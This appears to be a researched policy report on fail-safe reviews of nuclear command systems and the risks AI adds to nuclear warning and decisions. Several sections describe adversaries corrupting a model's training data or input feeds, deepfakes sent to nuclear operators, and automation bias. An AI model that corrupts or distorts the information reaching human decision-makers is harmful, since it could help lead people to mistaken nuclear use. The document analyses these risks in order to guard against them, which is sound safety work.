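# Fail-safe reviews and crisis exercises as national safeguards against nuclear accidents involving AI

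## How nuclear weapons are controlled and where AI enters

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. Each runs a system of people, sensors, networks and procedures to detect an attack, help a leader decide on a response and carry the order to the forces. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. A fault in the system, or in the weapons themselves, could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. A state can use fail-safe reviews and crisis exercises to look for such faults without a treaty or a rival's cooperation.

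A fail-safe review is a periodic examination of a state's nuclear weapons, warning systems and NC3 for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-safe device is one that stays harmless when it breaks down. In a nuclear weapon system, this means that a failure leaves the bomb unexploded or the missile in its silo.

In a crisis exercise, officials or military officers practice making decisions in an invented crisis. The exercise may be a discussion around a table, a game between opposing sides or a drill on the real command systems.

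Fail-safe reviews and crisis exercises are older than today's artificial intelligence (AI), which gives the people who run them new things to check. Software already sorts and summarises part of the intelligence that reaches military commanders. In time it may also help to judge whether a missile warning is real.

### Accidental, unauthorised and mistaken use

Accidental use is a detonation or launch that no person chose. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of it. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way down, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding.

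Unauthorised use occurs when someone deliberately uses a nuclear weapon without the authority to do so. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of touch with Moscow while American ships dropped practice depth charges around it. According to one crew member, the captain told his men to ready a nuclear torpedo, but decided to surface instead after talking with two other officers.

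Mistaken use occurs when the proper authority gives a valid order because of a false belief, most obviously that enemy missiles are on their way. In January 1995, Russian warning crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they recognised the error.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better switches and locks do a great deal to prevent accidents and stop rogue crews, but they can't stop a mistaken order, because the person with the false belief also holds the codes. Most of the worry about AI concerns mistaken use.

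### The always/never requirement

Governments want two kinds of control over their nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system, defines both by their official names. Positive control means that the forces can always carry out the president's order exactly as given, and negative control means that no weapon can ever be used without such an order.

These demands conflict because many devices that help meet one make the other harder to meet. A permissive action link, for example, is a coded lock inside a warhead or delivery system that opens only with a code from higher authority. It keeps a rogue crew from arming the weapon, but if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the code, it also keeps a loyal crew from obeying a lawful order. Handing out codes in advance solves the second problem but brings back the first. The rule that two people must act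 together has a similar drawback, since a two-person crew with one casualty can do nothing. Some improvements, such as a more reliable radio, serve both demands, but enough involve a tradeoff that designers cannot simply keep adding safeguards. Hays adds that engineers built the coded locks partly to slow things down and leave time for a last human check, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems tuned for speed.

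Warning systems face a similar conflict between avoiding false alarms, which are reports of attacks that are not happening, and avoiding missed attacks, which are real ones that the system fails to report. For any given sensor, the operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A sensor set to respond to faint traces will sometimes respond to sunlight or space debris, while one set to respond only to strong traces may miss a small or stealthy attack. The operator can reduce both errors by using a better sensor or adding a second one that works on a different principle. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call these errors false positives and false negatives and argue that heavier reliance on AI may raise the risk of both.

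No state has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. Anyone reading a warning screen should take this into account.

### From warning to order

The American system is the best documented, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of government policy that Hays cites, gives it five functions:

- detection, warning and the characterisation of an attack;
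- nuclear planning that adapts to the crisis;
- the conference in which the president decides;
- the receipt and execution of the president's orders;
- the management and direction of the forces.

According to Hays, intercontinental missiles may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and missiles from a submarine or a nearby country may leave only a few minutes. The US government publishes no timetable for the steps within that time. The best-known figures are estimates by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who spent his later career studying command systems.

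Detection comes first. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. Later in the flight, large radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere detect the missiles themselves. Because the satellites sense heat and the radars use radio echoes, a fault in one system should not affect the other.

According to Blair, officers at the warning centre then have about three minutes to report how confident they are in the data. If they cannot dismiss it, a series of scripted conference calls begins. The early calls assess the warning. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president and the secretary of defense with the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The briefing on the president's options might last as little as thirty seconds.

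Only the US president can decide to use the country's nuclear weapons. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a case with war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. By common estimates, the president would have ten minutes or less to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

The Pentagon's command centre then turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. The message goes out at once by radio, satellite and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check it against sealed codes, and two people must act together at each step. Blair put the time from decision to launch at about five minutes for missiles in silos and fifteen for those on submarines. Nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

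This time limit applies only if a president means to fire before the enemy's missiles land. He could also wait for the first detonations, or for the end of the attack, and retaliate with whatever survives. Hays notes that the United States deliberately keeps its intentions vague. Other states have different arrangements and use some terms differently. Su and colleagues write that in China, NC3 refers mainly to the software of the technical command systems.

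### June 1980 and September 1983

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and shortly afterwards many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any pattern, and screens at different command posts disagreed. Officers at the warning centre in Colorado checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Three days later the false warning recurred. Technicians traced it to a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in equipment that passed messages from the warning centre to the other posts. The centre tested the line by constantly sending messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos.

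The Soviet case is harder because the sensor itself was wrong. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that received data from Oko, a new and partly automated satellite warning system. The system reported one American missile, and then four more, with high confidence. Petrov had minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, he knew the system was not fully ready, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors.

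The Americans caught the 1980 fault by comparing two sources that should have agreed. Petrov relied on his knowledge of how wars start and how new equipment behaves, which the warning system did not supply. AI software that merges every feed into one score could hide the kind of disagreement that revealed the 1980 fault, unless its designers make sure to show it. A system trained only on sensor data would not have learned what a plausible first strike looks like.

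### Kinds of AI and where they fit

Computers have been in this chain since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network processed radar data to track bombers. Early missile-warning radars automatically filtered out clutter, and the warning satellites of the 1970s identified missile plumes by their infrared signature. Whether all of this counts as AI depends on the definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of 30 specialists, defines AI broadly to include "classic" AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote; machine learning, which finds patterns in training data; and generative AI, which produces new text or images.

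These methods do roughly three jobs in the NC3 chain. The first is recognizing patterns close to the sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Such methods could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or monitor the sensors' readings for signs of a fault.

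Data fusion is a step further along and combines satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are further along still. They could summarise reports for a commander, outline how an adversary might react or propose options.

AI can also be sorted by function, and the workshop participants tried to rank the risks that way. They ranked maintenance lowest, because when software predicts that a part will wear out, there is time for a person to check its output. They also considered early warning a low-stakes use, at least where rule-based software combines streams of data. They thought planning, targeting and advice to decision-makers were riskier. They placed intelligence in between, and were more concerned about it when it involved generative AI.

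Early warning's place in that ranking is open to doubt. The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 both arose in early-warning equipment much simpler than what is available now. The participants themselves held that AI does best with plenty of real data and is most worrying where a rapid decision depends on an output that nobody has time to verify. An AI system that warned of nuclear attack would have no real examples to learn from, and people would have only minutes to check its output. Su and colleagues raise the same data problem for nuclear crises in general, since there have been only a few.

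Much of the case for AI in this chain is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Hays argues that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences among more people. Some at the workshop feared that fast analysis would instead encourage fast decisions and leave a leader less time. Both could be right about different systems. An assessment that arrives two minutes sooner gives the president two more minutes only if the deadline stays the same.

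### What is in use and what is proposed

There is little public information about how AI is actually used in nuclear forces, and two of the better sources seem to contradict each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the United States already uses classic AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres for early warning. It is probably exploring machine learning as well, and whether it is considering generative AI is unclear. Three months later, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan is a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse intelligence with AI, so he should be well informed. The sources most likely differ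 because he means modern, learned systems, while the workshop's definition also covers old rule-based ones.

Later reports fit that reading. Hays wrote in January 2026 that Strategic Command had begun to explore how AI could speed up human decisions, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. By June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though some work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3.

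The military made two requests to industry in the second half of 2026. In August, TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* described one of them, an Air Force search for an AI agent to combine maintenance records, design drawings and other data on the Minuteman III missile, now scattered across some 60 unconnected systems. The Air Force's notice gives AI no role in launching or operating the missiles.

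The other request, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is much closer to the warning problem. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, set a deadline of 24 September for replies. The notice calls for software that fuses satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified reports on space and missile threats, and that displays new data within five seconds, or ideally two. Its outputs must carry confidence scores and show where the data came from, the sort of feature that would have helped in 1980. They must also feed directly into automated command-and-control systems, and the alerts may serve workflows that are fully automated or have a person in the loop. The notice does not mention NC3, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the software as a tool for missile defence. Still, the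 people who warn the president would obviously be interested in a picture of missile threats good enough for missile defence.

The American military routinely uses AI outside the nuclear system. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a military version of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 for work with sensitive but unclassified information. Agahi writes that American forces also used AI to analyse intelligence and pick out possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran.

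The United States keeps its rules for certifying NC3 equipment secret, and most other nuclear states publish even less. The lack of public evidence that any nuclear command system uses machine learning is therefore only weak evidence that none does.

### How AI can mislead a system that contains none

Even if a state kept all AI out of its NC3, its leader could still act on information that AI produced. Several governments have promised that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but these promises do not cover the information those humans receive. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can undermine the information on which the human decides.

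The plainest route for AI to influence nuclear decisions is through ordinary intelligence work. Suppose an image-recognition tool wrongly reports that a rival's mobile missile launchers have left their bases. An analyst includes the finding in a summary, perhaps with a language model's help, and the summary goes into a broader assessment that omits the finding's source. Commanders raise the alert level. Some hours later, a satellite registers an ambiguous flash. Warning officers would have dismissed it the day before, but now they have a reason to believe it, even though no component of the nuclear system has failed. Shanahan thinks this kind of influence is especially hard to guard against because decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their view.

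Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. Shanahan expects it to be strongest under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. The workshop participants pointed to research in which people followed a machine's directions even when they could see reasons not to, the opposite of what Petrov is famous for doing.

Cyber operations are a second source of risk. An attacker can distort a model's output by corrupting its training data or input feeds, without accessing a nuclear computer. Some equipment also serves both nuclear and conventional operations. The AEHF communications satellites carry nuclear orders, but Hays notes that most of their traffic is conventional. A cyberattack meant to hamper a conventional campaign could therefore look to people in the command post like the start of a nuclear campaign.

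AI can also produce deepfakes, synthetic audio or video of real people, which could show a rival's leader announcing a strike or one's own general ordering an alert. Such fakes could be sent privately. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 specialists, describe how an adversary could use commercial data to identify the people who run a nuclear force and send each of them tailored messages on unmonitored private phones and accounts, where only the targets would see them.

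Shanahan argues that, at a minimum, anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options should have to disclose it. He wants such influences traced in advance, because in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the advice.

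## The two American fail-safe reviews and what they changed

The United States is the only country publicly known to have reviewed all its nuclear safeguards together. It has done so twice, as Berghofer writes in *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network. An independent commission did the first review in 1990–92, and the second ended in 2024. Most of the reviews' findings are secret. A narrower inquiry into warhead safety, from the same period as the first review, is much better documented and gives the clearest public view of what outside experts can find in a nuclear arsenal.

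### The Drell panel and the missing dimension

In 1990 the armed services committees of Congress asked three physicists whether American nuclear weapons were safe enough. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, which also included John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. The House Armed Services Committee published their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), which deals mainly with accidents and does not cover the command system.

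The government had set numerical limits for such accidents in 1968. In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components would set off a warhead was to be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In an accident, such as a fire or a crash, the limit was one in a million. The United States had roughly 20,000 warheads in 1990, so a one-in-a-billion risk for each comes to about a one-in-50,000 chance that any of them would ever go off this way.

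Nobody can directly test for odds as low as one in a million, so engineers calculate them by multiplying the odds that each safeguard will fail. In the best designs of the time, the circuits that detonate the warhead sat inside a sealed region, and power could enter only through two switches called strong links. One closed only when an operator entered a code, and the other only when it sensed the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that an accident would defeat a single strong link less than one time in a thousand. The chance of both failing was therefore less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

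That calculation holds only if the two strong links fail independently. If a fire hot enough to defeat the first link also defeats the second one time in ten, the chance of losing both is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The designers guarded against this by adding a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the warhead cannot explode without. Heat or crushing destroys the weak link before the strong links fail, leaving the weapon a dud. The bombs that fell on Goldsboro in 1961 had no such system. Sandia National Laboratory developed it in 1972, but by 1990 only 52 percent of the stockpile had it.

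The most unsettling finding was that some warheads carried a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than their designers had believed. Until the late 1980s, designers had simulated accidental explosions in two dimensions. Supercomputers then became more than a hundred times faster, which made realistic three-dimensional models possible. According to Drell, Foster and Townes in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), a published extract of the report, the new results showed that the old models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. Decades of handling the warheads without a nuclear accident had not revealed the error.

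The most worrying weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried on bombers that stood loaded and ready beside their runways. Its warhead lacked the strong and weak links. If an engine caught fire during a drill, or another aircraft crashed into a parked bomber, the accident could scatter plutonium or conceivably cause a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers on 8 June 1990.

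Cheney acted six months before the panel reported, and after the problem had become public, so this change can't be credited to the panel. Warnings about the missile went back to 1974. The panel did object to keeping the missiles in reserve, because the Air Force would load them again in a crisis, when crews would be under the most strain. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert as the Cold War ended, which dealt with the runway danger more thoroughly than a new warhead would have.

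The panel had less effect on the Navy's Trident II missile. Its W88 warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, so if the motor exploded during loading, it could throw fragments into them. The missile used a propellant that can detonate, and the warheads used a conventional high explosive that can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour. An insensitive explosive was available and needed an impact of 1,200 miles an hour or more, but it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. To use it, the Navy would have had to accept a slightly smaller yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. A safer propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. The panel asked for an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile while warhead production was stopped. The Navy kept the design, and the W88 is still in service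 with a conventional explosive.

Drell and his colleagues also asked why the government had left known faults alone for so long. Two earlier inquiries, in 1985 and 1988, had complained of the same delay. The first found that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer, but nobody began modifying weapons until 1984. The panel blamed the delay partly on how the government organised its safety checks. Each weapon had a safety group, but the chair always came from the service that would use the weapon, as did most of the members. The panel thought their careers gave them a conflict of interest.

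The panel proposed a red team for every weapon, a group of experts who would attack the design to find its faults. Nobody from the weapon's development team could join. If the red team and the designers could not agree, the red team could appeal to higher officials, up to the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that designers would have to show that a weapon was safe and could no longer rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

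### How the Kirkpatrick commission worked

The Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction carried out the first comprehensive review, which covered much that the Drell panel had left out, including the system that carries the order to fire. Most people call the committee the Kirkpatrick commission, after its chair, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Pentagon has released only a redacted version of the commission's 1992 report. The best guide to it is the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for such reviews.

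Berghofer writes that Congress mandated the review, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that Cheney chartered it. According to *The Fail-Safe Review*, another of the group's publications, Cheney acted with the strong support of Sam Nunn, who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This probably explains the difference, since Congress seems to have pressed for the review without passing a law to require it.

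Cheney asked the commission to judge whether the command system met both halves of the always/never requirement. The charter also asked it to study coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a weapon after launch, and to find ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war starting through accident, misinterpretation, miscalculation, terrorism or an unexpected technical breakthrough.

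Three working groups assisted Kirkpatrick, on security, technology and risk reduction. The detailed work came from five study groups:

- policy and requirements;
- a review of the weapon systems;
- an assessment of the command and control system;
- remote destruct options;
- positive control devices.

Reviewers of a nuclear arsenal have to be both well informed and independent, which is a hard combination to find. They need a security clearance to see the faults, but people who have worked inside the system long enough to know where to look usually have former colleagues and past decisions to defend. Both American reviews used people who had access to secrets but did not belong to the nuclear forces, an arrangement Berghofer calls semi-independent.

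According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the commission protected its judgment in three further ways. It took briefings from leading specialists outside government, so it did not depend entirely on the Pentagon's account of its own system. It used red teams, as the Drell panel had urged for individual weapons. It also considered dissenting views on the study groups' results. In most committees, a minority that suspects a fault gives way so that the report can be unanimous, and the secretary who reads it never learns that anyone was worried. This is especially harmful when the subject is a rare failure, because the majority can point to years in which nothing went wrong.

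### Locks at sea and weapons that could be recalled

The Air Force's land-based missiles and bombers already depended on codes from higher authority, but the officers of a missile submarine, acting together, could have fired without receiving a code from outside. The Navy justified this by the "always" half of the requirement. A submerged submarine is hard to reach even in peacetime, so in a war its crew might never receive the code. The commission's technology group studied electronic locks with encrypted codes for all nuclear weapon systems at sea.

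Devices that work after launch are a bolder idea, because they are among the few safeguards that would help against mistaken use, which locks cannot prevent. Being able to destroy a missile in flight would give the president up to half an hour more to discover the mistake. The study group considered such devices for long-range missiles on land and at sea and for cruise missiles, and later for short-range missiles and bombs.

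It ended with five options, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists as passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. The names suggest that with active destruct, the owner would send a signal to destroy the weapon, while with active enable, the weapon would stay harmless unless the owner sent a signal to confirm the attack. A broken radio link would therefore leave an active-enable weapon inert, but would stop the owner from destroying an active-destruct weapon. However, an enemy who could jam the signal would have a defence against active enable, and one who stole the code for active destruct could destroy an entire retaliatory strike in the air. A bi-national scheme might have involved the rival itself, which would make sense only if both sides feared an accident more than they feared each other.

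In 1992 the commission judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. Its suggestions for dealing with Russia included direct links between the governments, joint work on timely warning of launches, a shared dictionary of command-and-control terms and talks on taking forces out of service early. More generally, it favoured stricter reliability standards for personnel, and agreements to consult other states after an incident with a nuclear weapon. It also suggested sharing some safety technology with other countries, case by case. One paragraph dealt with China, and the government has kept all of that paragraph secret.

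### Fifty steps and one well-documented change

Andreasen (2024) gives the most generous account of how much of this happened. He writes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that in 1992 the commission authorised more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. He directed defence policy and arms control at the National Security Council from 1993 to 2001, so he was well placed to see what became of those steps. But the commission was an advisory committee and could only make recommendations, so his figure counts proposals and does not establish how many the Pentagon carried out.

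There is good evidence that one proposal, to fit coded control devices on ballistic missile submarines, was carried out. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and its 1995 annual statement to Congress both refer to plans for the devices. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, later accounts indicate that the Navy finished fitting them in 1996 or 1997. Since then, a crew has needed a code from higher authority before it can launch. The change closed a gap in protection against unauthorised use and overcame a serious objection from the "always" side.

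The evidence for everything else is thin. One public statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified some procedures for the emergency action messages that carry launch orders. At least four of the commission's ideas for reducing risk also appear in a Pentagon paper supporting Bush's arms initiatives, but that paper dates from November 1991, when the commission was still at work. Either group could have taken the ideas from the other, or both could have thought of them separately. There is no public evidence that the United States ever fitted the destruct devices to its operational missiles.

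Secrecy makes this hard to interpret. A government that has repaired a weakness in its command system has good reason not to announce it, so we would expect a short public list whether the Pentagon carried out two of the steps or forty-five. The public evidence supports only the claim that the review contributed to one significant safeguard, locks at sea. The commission seems to have turned an old argument with the Navy into a decision, though the idea was not its own, since Cheney's charter had told it to study these locks. The review's supporters often go further and describe it as a clear success. *The Fail-Safe Review*, for instance, refers to important improvements that the government later implemented.

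### The second review

No American government repeated the review for thirty years, although the command system moved from magnetic tape to digital networks in that time. Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who now lead the Nuclear Threat Initiative together, began campaigning for a new review in early 2020. Congress responded with Section 1644 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2022, the annual defence policy law.

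The law, as Andreasen quotes it, requires the secretary of defense to arrange an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability of covered nuclear systems" that proceeds "in a manner similar to" the Kirkpatrick commission's. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review specified that this review would cover the weapons, NC3 and the network that detects and assesses an attack. The American false alarm of June 1980 began in that warning network. Congress's stated reason for the review, which Berghofer quotes, was the rise of new threats in the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains". That list does not mention AI, which is not surprising because the law passed eleven months before the release of ChatGPT.

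Little is public about who conducted the second review. According to *The Fail-Safe Review*, the law requires the secretary to charter an independent federal advisory committee, as Cheney had done. The sentences Andreasen quotes from the law would allow other arrangements. Berghofer refers only to semi-independent third parties with access to secrets. Readers therefore can't judge the second review by its members and methods, as they can Kirkpatrick's commission.

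The review was almost certainly completed in late 2024. In September 2024 Andreasen expected the results that autumn, Berghofer writes that the reviewers finished shortly before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the year as 2024.

The sources conflict over whether Congress has heard the results. In October 2025 Berghofer thought one could assume that it had not, and she noted that the Trump administration had said nothing in public about the review or about carrying out its findings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says in its current account of its fail-safe work that the review "was concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress". The Initiative is probably the better guide, because it had worked with Congress on the mandate and would be likely to know, while Berghofer was inferring from silence. Both could also be right if the briefing took place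 after October 2025. The public cannot learn from a classified briefing whether the Pentagon has changed anything.

No one has said publicly whether the reviewers looked at AI, though they had reason to, since they were working in the years when large language models became widely available. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear state. It argued that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. This weakly suggests that the 2024 review did not deal thoroughly with AI, because the group would have had an obvious example to cite if it had known of such a review. But the group may not know what the secret report contains.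 AI has also changed so much since 2024 that even a thorough chapter on it would now need rewriting.

Section 1644 ordered one review and did not set a date for another. Andreasen wanted the next president to make such reviews a regular institution. There have been only two in more than thirty years, so it would be a stretch to call them "periodic" unless they become regular.

### The checks that run all the time

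Between these rare reviews, the United States relies on routine checks, most of them by the organisations that own the weapons.

Safety groups in the armed services study each weapon system and write the rules for handling it. When the Drell panel described them in 1990, they worked from four standards in a Pentagon directive of 1984. There had to be positive measures, meaning design features or procedures that exist mainly for safety, to do the following:

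- keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion;
- stop anyone from deliberately arming or firing it without a proper order;
- prevent anyone from arming or firing it inadvertently;
- keep it physically secure.

A president could start a war on a false warning without violating any of the four standards, because the launch would follow a proper order. The groups' method suits warheads and missiles, which have clear boundaries and change slowly. It suits the flow of information to a leader much less well, although the Air Force has separate safety criteria for nuclear software.

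Inspectors then check whether the units follow the rules. They watch crews handle weapons, examine their records and test the guards, and a unit that fails can lose its certification for nuclear work. Inspections are good at catching sloppy practice but cannot find faults in the rules. A 2014 review of the nuclear forces also found problems with the inspections.

The permanent law on the armed forces, reproduced in Civic Source's *Title 10, Chapter 24*, contains two further checks. Section 492 requires four senior officials to assess the nuclear delivery systems and the command system in every even-numbered year: the head of Strategic Command, the director of the Navy's missile programme, and the commanders of the Air Force's Global Strike Command and its forces in Europe. Each reports on the safety, security, reliability and military effectiveness of the systems he or she is responsible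 for. The latest reports were due on 1 December 2026. They must reach the president by 1 March 2027 and Congress two weeks later, and may be classified.

Section 499 requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess jointly, at least once a year, whether the nuclear command system could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another state that they consider a threat. Each commander must state how confident they are that the deterrent would survive the most capable attacker, and explain the technical basis for their conclusions. Their report goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an oversight council to the secretary of defense, who sends it to Congress. The requirement ends on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

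This is the most demanding of the regular checks, and parts of it would cover AI. For example, an enemy's corruption of the data fed to a warning model would be a cyberattack. But a model can also produce misleading output without any attack, when conditions differ from those in its training data, and Section 499 does not require anyone to look for that. Both sections also have a weakness that the Drell panel found in the old safety groups. The officers who run the system write the assessment, and although they know the system best, they also have the most to lose from a damning report.

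### The law on AI and nuclear launch

Congress first set a policy on AI in nuclear command in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The provision allows AI in strategic communications and in early warning, where mistaken nuclear use usually starts, but keeps human judgment over critical decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons.

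The act for 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, seems to have added little on AI in nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes provisions to keep at least 400 land-based missiles deployed and to speed up new weapons, but none on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a subtitle on military AI in general. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the measures include a steering committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing AI models.

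In 2026 the White House and the Senate both returned to the subject. Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI operates within the chain of command.

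Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence act for 2027 that goes further than the 2025 policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would flatly prohibit the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt a broader proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, whose separate bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting.

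A ban on letting AI make launch decisions would have some value because it would bind future governments, but nobody in the American government has publicly proposed this. Other parts of the draft could do more to reveal faults. For autonomous weapons and military AI, the draft would require a way for people to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would give later reviewers a record of how military AI goes wrong in practice, which Kirkpatrick's commission could not have had.

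The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House passed its own version of the act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators for the two chambers had agreed on. The nuclear ban will become law only if that text includes it, Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

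## What a review examines when a nuclear system uses AI

### Devices that fail safely

In 1958 the US Strategic Air Command adopted a bomber procedure called Fail Safe. Commanders could send bombers towards the Soviet Union on a doubtful warning, because each crew would turn back at a set point unless it received a coded order to continue. A crew whose radio broke down would therefore fly home, whereas if crews had needed an order to turn back, a broken radio could have started a war.

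Engineers use "safe state" to mean the condition a system should enter when it fails. For coded locks and the two-person rule, the safe state is the missile staying in its silo, which is what happens if the code or the second officer is missing. These safeguards require certain steps before a weapon can be used, and most failures leave a step undone, so the weapon stays unused.

But some failures can trigger an action, as when a short circuit or lightning strike sends power down a wire that should be dead. Weapon designers guard against this with a unique signal, a long pattern of pulses that a strong link must receive in the right order before it will close. The usual American pattern has 24 pulses of two kinds, which gives about 17 million possible sequences, so stray electricity is very unlikely to produce the right one.

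### Safety rules for nuclear software

The US Air Force applies the same thinking to software. The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or make safe a nuclear weapon. Some details may have changed since then. In *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, Segura describes a three-day meeting in 2025 where more than 80 specialists worked on a new edition.

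Several rules protect the unique signal. A program may not store the signal's pattern in a usable form, and may assemble it only after an operator acts. It may not fill in missing parts of a damaged signal, and it must overwrite the signal in memory after sending it.

Other rules make it harder to use a weapon than to stop. Launch or release requires two separate human confirmations that nobody could give by accident, but a single action must be enough to cancel at any point before then. Under these rules, failing to deliver a cancel command is a safety problem, while failing to deliver a launch command is a reliability problem. Designers should avoid any system that arms a weapon unless someone intervenes. The manual suggests adding a small device that only monitors a regular signal from the main computer. If the signal stops, the device switches off every function that readies the weapon,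 so the weapon stays safe if the computer crashes.

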